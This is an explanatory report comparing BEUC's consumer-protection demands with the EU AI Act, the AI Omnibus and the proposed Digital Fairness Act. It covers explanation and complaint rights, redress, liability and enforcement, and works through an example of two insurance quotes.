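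The AI Act bans some of the worst examples anyway. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to work out someone's race, sexual orientation, sex life, politics, religion or philosophy, or whether she belongs to a trade union. Article 5(1)(d) bans predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that someone will commit a crime. Neither ban covers a program that is supposed to tell from a job applicant's face whether she is honest.

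### Who has to prove it?

To make the bans effective, BEUC wanted to reverse the burden of proof "in all disputes involving individuals". Normally, a consumer who accuses a company of manipulation has to prove it, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the company's software. Under BEUC's plan, the company would have to prove that it had complied.

The problem is real, but under BEUC's proposal any accusation, however weak, would have forced a company to prove that it had not manipulated someone. BEUC was also inconsistent about who should carry the burden of proof, placing it on the entity "using" the AI system in the summary and on the entity "behind" it in the chapter. The difference matters because a hairdresser who uses a bought-in booking assistant, unlike its developer, can't prove much about how it works.

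Article 5 of the final Act has no such rule. BEUC has since asked for something milder in consumer law. Its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would require businesses to prove compliance only "if consumers signal potential misconduct". According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission also consulted on reversing the burden of proof where consumers or authorities have disproportionate difficulty getting the information they need. That test is more sensible because it applies only where the imbalance of information prevents someone from proving a case.

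### The 2026 ban on sexual images

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. BEUC did not call for either ban in 2021. The European Parliament and Council added them in the AI Omnibus because "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos into nude ones, had become widespread.

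A provider breaks the law if it sells a system made for this purpose. It also breaks the law if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them, such as filtering requests or training the model to refuse. BEUC had wanted a similar test for manipulation, covering "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended uses.

A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. But the Act's definition of "deployer" leaves out personal use, so if a teenager uses one of these apps on a classmate's photo at home, the company that supplied the app breaches the Act and the teenager doesn't, though he may well be committing a crime under other laws.

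### The Digital Fairness Act

In 2021, the Commission defended its narrow bans on manipulation partly by pointing to existing consumer law. Its 2024 review of that law found gaps and legal uncertainty. The *Digital Fairness Act*, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, is meant to fix these problems. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add new rules for digital services. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it.

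On manipulation, the proposal is closer than the AI Act to what BEUC wanted in 2021. Article 10, as quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The ban doesn't require significant harm, and it applies whether or not the trader uses AI, which matters because many tricks, such as a long series of cancellation screens, don't need AI. The proposal also lists ten manipulative designs that would always be illegal, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

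The test for vulnerability would also change. Article 5(3) includes "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", which should cover many people in grief. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, but Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, complains that being vulnerable "is no longer enough". The requirement of gravity seems to exclude a shopper who is merely tired or lonely, and the test falls far short of treating every consumer as vulnerable.

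The rules on personalisation are weaker. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the advertising uses sensitive data such as health data. Article 13 would ban harmful personalised prices only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out, so the bans would rarely affect a trader that knows little about its customers' circumstances. An insurer could still charge a loyalty penalty to an ordinary adult. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option had included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerability, but Article 12 omits it.

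*EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (BEUC, 2026) came out the day before the proposal and supported it. BEUC's director general called the law "much-needed" and asked Parliament and the Council to back its aims.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights network EDRi, supports the list of banned designs but thinks the proposal leaves consumers to protect themselves from addictive features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, since companies would mostly have to provide only an off switch. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies make the choice so tiresome that people blame the law. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that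 people opt in to such features. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, so it is weak evidence of what consumers in general want.

Companies object to the whole project. Goutbeek (2025) reports in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law already deals with these harms. The Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv warns of disproportionate red tape. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but says the practices spread anyway because authorities had to prove unfairness through a complex legal assessment each time. A list of banned designs would make that part of their work much easier.

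## What can a consumer do when an AI system causes harm?

BEUC objected that the 2021 proposal gave consumers no right to complain to an authority, demand an explanation or claim compensation if a banned practice or a faulty high-risk system harmed them. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission had promised that redress would be "made possible" when AI infringed fundamental rights, but no article provided it.

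BEUC asked for a full set of rights, partly modelled on the GDPR. The final Act's short section on remedies includes a right to complain and a right to an explanation. Consumers still depend on other laws for almost everything else.

### Explanation and objection

BEUC wanted consumers to have a right to an explanation of any AI decision that may affect them individually, including how the system works, what it is for and how it arrived at its result. Article 86 of the final Act is much narrower. In the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the right covers only decisions that a deployer makes based on an Annex III system's output, and critical infrastructure is exempt. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.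 The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

Because of the words "they consider", a woman whose bank refuses her credit over a low score only has to believe that the refusal harmed her fundamental rights, not prove it. But financial loss isn't on the list of harms, so she would need to argue, for example, that the score was discriminatory. *Recital 171* (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website) may narrow the right further, because it refers to decisions "based mainly upon" the system's output. A bank could reply that its staff had weighed the score against other factors.

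Under Article 26(11), deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps make, a decision about them. This matters because few people would ask for an explanation of a system they had never heard of.

The final Act doesn't give consumers the right to object to a decision or have a human review it. BEUC wanted both rights for decisions with a significant impact. Deployers must assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems, but the Act doesn't let a loan applicant insist that one of them look at her file. Article 22 of the GDPR does let people contest some automated decisions and ask for human intervention.

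A decision about a particular person nearly always uses data about her, so BEUC's objection that this right depends on personal data seems fairly weak. A bigger limitation is that Article 22 covers only decisions that software makes without real human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice reduced this problem in a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA by ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. BEUC's version would have covered any algorithmic decision with a significant impact. Companies would have had to pay for more reviews, and human reviewers have biases too, but an applicant could at least have pointed out that the system had her income wrong.

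### How much is a complaint worth?

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that a company has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, one of the national bodies that enforce most of it. The right belongs to "any natural or legal person", so a consumer organisation can complain in its own name, without a mandate from a victim. The complainant needs no specific interest in the case, according to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe. BEUC had asked for a right to complain on these terms.

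The authority only has to take complaints "into account" in its market surveillance and handle them under its own procedures. *Obligations regarding other AI systems*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the right in the same modest terms. The Act sets no deadline and doesn't require the authority to investigate, reach a decision or reply. If 200 people complain about the same recruitment program, the authority could treat the complaints as a sign of problems with recruitment programs in general and inspect a different one.

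Data protection law gives complainants stronger rights than the AI Act does. A data protection authority must investigate a complaint to an appropriate extent, and the complainant can go to court if the authority doesn't inform her of its progress or outcome within three months. People who complain under the AI Act may have similar rights in national administrative law, but these differ between countries.

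BEUC wanted any consumer complaint to count as "sufficient reasons" for an investigation, which the authority would have to finish within six months. This probably goes too far, because a few hundred weak complaints could take up all of a small authority's time. Requiring the authority only to reply with reasons would take much less work. The European Parliament and Council created a similar duty in the AI Omnibus, but only towards national authorities. When a national authority asks the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to look into a system, the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act.

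Lawmakers also rejected a general duty on companies to run a complaints service and answer quickly. The closest provision in the Act is Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, notes that this duty covers public authorities and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price insurance, although for insurance it covers only life and health policies. The assessment must describe the deployer's "complaint mechanisms", but the article doesn't require the deployer to answer complaints, so an insurer could presumably comply by providing an email address.

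### Compensation and group claims

BEUC asked for a right to compensation for both material and non-material damage, but the final Act does not include one. According to Recital 170 on the European Commission's website, EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights AI systems affect. BEUC had disputed this claim in 2021.

The Act also has no equivalent of Article 80 of the GDPR, which lets people appoint a non-profit organisation to exercise certain rights for them. A consumer organisation can complain about a bank's credit-scoring system, but the Act gives it no right to demand an explanation on behalf of the bank's customers.

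BEUC got the collective redress it asked for. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions, which are court cases that a qualified body brings on behalf of many consumers. BEUC considered these the only realistic way to get justice, because individuals would rarely sue over AI. That seems right at least for small losses, where a lawyer would cost more than the consumer had lost.

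In December 2023, BEUC welcomed the fact that consumers could go to court as a group if an AI system caused "mass harm". This is true but a little optimistic, because the 2020 directive on representative actions provides only a procedure and the AI Act contains no right to compensation. An organisation seeking compensation for consumers must therefore rely on another EU or national rule, such as national tort law or the EU rules on unfair commercial practices, which have their own remedies.

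Representative actions are more useful for stopping a practice. A consumer organisation seeking an injunction doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company acted intentionally. Article 110 has applied since 27 July 2026, so an organisation could already sue a shop whose AI manipulates customers in breach of Article 5, but it can't yet sue over the delayed high-risk duties.

### Two insurance quotes

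Suppose Anna asks for life insurance and Ben for home insurance. AI systems set both prices, with no human involved, and both quotes are surprisingly high. Only Anna's quote comes from a high-risk system, because lawmakers left home insurance off the AI Act's list of such systems.

| What they can demand | Anna (life insurance) | Ben (home insurance) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a high-risk system helped set the price (AI Act, Article 26(11)) | From 2 December 2027 | Never |
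| An explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | In practice, from 2 December 2027 | Never |
| A complaint to an authority (AI Act, Article 85) | Since 2 August 2026 | Since 2 August 2026 |
| A copy of their personal data (GDPR) | Since May 2018 | Since May 2018 |
| The logic behind the price, and human review (GDPR) | Since May 2018, if the effect is serious enough | Since May 2018, if the effect is serious enough |
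| Compensation for a breach of the GDPR | Since May 2018 | Since May 2018 |

The AI Omnibus delayed the chapter that contains Article 26(11), but Article 86 is in a different chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Anna's insurer could object that no system is legally high-risk yet, because Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is among the delayed articles. Anna could answer that lawmakers chose not to delay Article 86 and that it mentions Annex III directly.

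Anna would probably lose anyway, because Article 111(2) exempts older high-risk systems from the whole Act apart from the bans. The exemption applies to "operators", who include deployers such as her insurer, and every system in use today will count as older. If her insurer keeps the same system after 2027, she may still get no notice or explanation.

Ben can complain under Article 85 only about an infringement of the Act, and an ordinary overpriced quote isn't one. He would have to show something like the exploitation of his vulnerability, with significant harm.

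So both are better off with the GDPR for now. They can ask for the data the insurer holds on them and correct mistakes, which might be enough if the price rests on false data, as it did in some of the Dutch cases BEUC cited. To learn the logic behind the price, they must show that the decision affects them significantly. In their guidance, the data protection authorities mention prices so high that they effectively shut someone out. Anna might meet this test if her bank won't give her a mortgage without life insurance. Ben probably won't if another insurer charges him a normal price.

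If they do qualify, the insurer must explain, in a way they can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that companies must give this explanation, so the insurer can't just send them a formula.

A high quote alone doesn't entitle either of them to money back. Compensation under the GDPR requires a breach and actual damage. Ben may have another option if he suspects that his postcode raised the price, since BEUC warned that postcodes can stand in for ethnicity. EU law on racial discrimination covers services such as insurance, and once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to disprove it. Ben has only one quote and would need many to see a pattern, but a consumer organisation could collect them.

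### Liability for defective AI

BEUC wanted the EU to revise its 1985 Product Liability Directive, which made manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. The victim had to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and BEUC wanted to reverse the burden of proof. It was also unclear whether software counted as a product.

The EU adopted a new directive, (EU) 2024/2853, in October 2024. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the old rules. The new directive explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal files.

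The new directive makes proof easier without reversing the burden of proof. Suppose an AI-controlled boiler overheats and burns down a kitchen. If the owner shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the boiler was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the boiler breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the owner may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the fire, was likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. This seems a fair compromise, although much depends on what courts consider "excessively difficult".

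None of this helps Anna or Ben, because the directive doesn't compensate for discrimination or purely financial loss, the main harms from AI that scores borrowers, screens job applicants or prices insurance. It also applies mostly to manufacturers, not to the banks and employers that use their products.

The Commission had proposed a second law for such cases in September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have applied to claims under national law that require proof of fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so.

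There were reasonable arguments for withdrawing the proposed AI Liability Directive. The new product liability rules already covered the most serious physical harms, and companies were still working out how to comply with the AI Act. The proposal would also have helped victims less than its name suggests, because it created no new right to compensation and victims would still have had to prove fault in most cases.

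But it would have applied where the product liability rules don't. If a recruitment program rejects a qualified applicant because its training data was bad, she has to show under national law what went wrong inside a system she can't examine, and that this was why she didn't get the job. Her best option may again be discrimination law, which only helps if the program treated her worse because of her sex, ethnicity or another protected trait.

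### Who enforces the Act?

For most consumers, public enforcement matters more than any lawsuit. BEUC worried that the 2021 proposal spread enforcement over too many national authorities, many of which lacked the money or expertise to examine AI. It asked for an EU body of technical experts to give these authorities non-binding advice on particular cases.

BEUC largely got what it asked for. Under Article 84, the Commission must designate testing centres that give national authorities independent technical or scientific advice on request. The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, mainly to warn the AI Office about dangerous general-purpose models. National authorities can call on the panel's members too, although they may have to pay.

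BEUC also wanted the Commission to be able to open a case itself when an AI system seemed risky and affected consumers in several countries, but no national authority had acted. The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office its own investigative powers in the AI Omnibus, but did not adopt BEUC's conditions. The AI Office is now the only enforcer for most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. It can act on its own initiative or after a consumer's complaint. It can inspect offices, demand access to systems and impose fines, which go to the EU budget rather than to victims.

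These are among the AI systems consumers use most, so the change benefits them. But the AI Office's powers depend on the type of system, not on whether national authorities are doing their job. If a small company sells a faulty credit-scoring program in ten countries and all ten authorities ignore it, the Commission can't take over the case.

BEUC also wanted companies to tell consumers immediately about any serious incident that affected them. The Act requires providers and deployers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the people affected. BEUC didn't get the broader definition of "serious incident" it wanted either. It gave the example of a faulty AI system in the electricity grid that overcharges households or cuts off their supply. The Act's definition doesn't include overcharging, and it covers a power cut only if the disruption to critical infrastructure is "serious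 and irreversible" or the cut causes another listed harm, such as a death.

BEUC also failed to get consumer organisations the right to request audits and to see the documents that providers write to show compliance. Article 77 gives access only to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, which can also ask for tests. Companies would have had good reason to worry about trade secrets if any campaign group could read their technical files. But a consumer organisation that suspects a system discriminates now has to persuade a public body to investigate, or get a court to order disclosure.

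How well any of this works depends on staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in late July that the Commission's unit for evaluating AI models had 36 people. The AI Omnibus calls for "adequate resources" for the AI Office but sets no number. The AI Office normally has five years to impose a fine. Under draft rules from October 2026, any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. Consumers could therefore wait longer for the result of a complaint.

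No one seems to have published a count of the national authorities that can handle complaints. Denmark still had no national supervisor on 6 August 2026, four days after the right to complain took effect, so Danes had nowhere to send a complaint, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). By early December 2026, no consumer complaint under Article 85 seems to have been reported anywhere in the EU. Consumers may well have made some, since authorities don't have to publish them.
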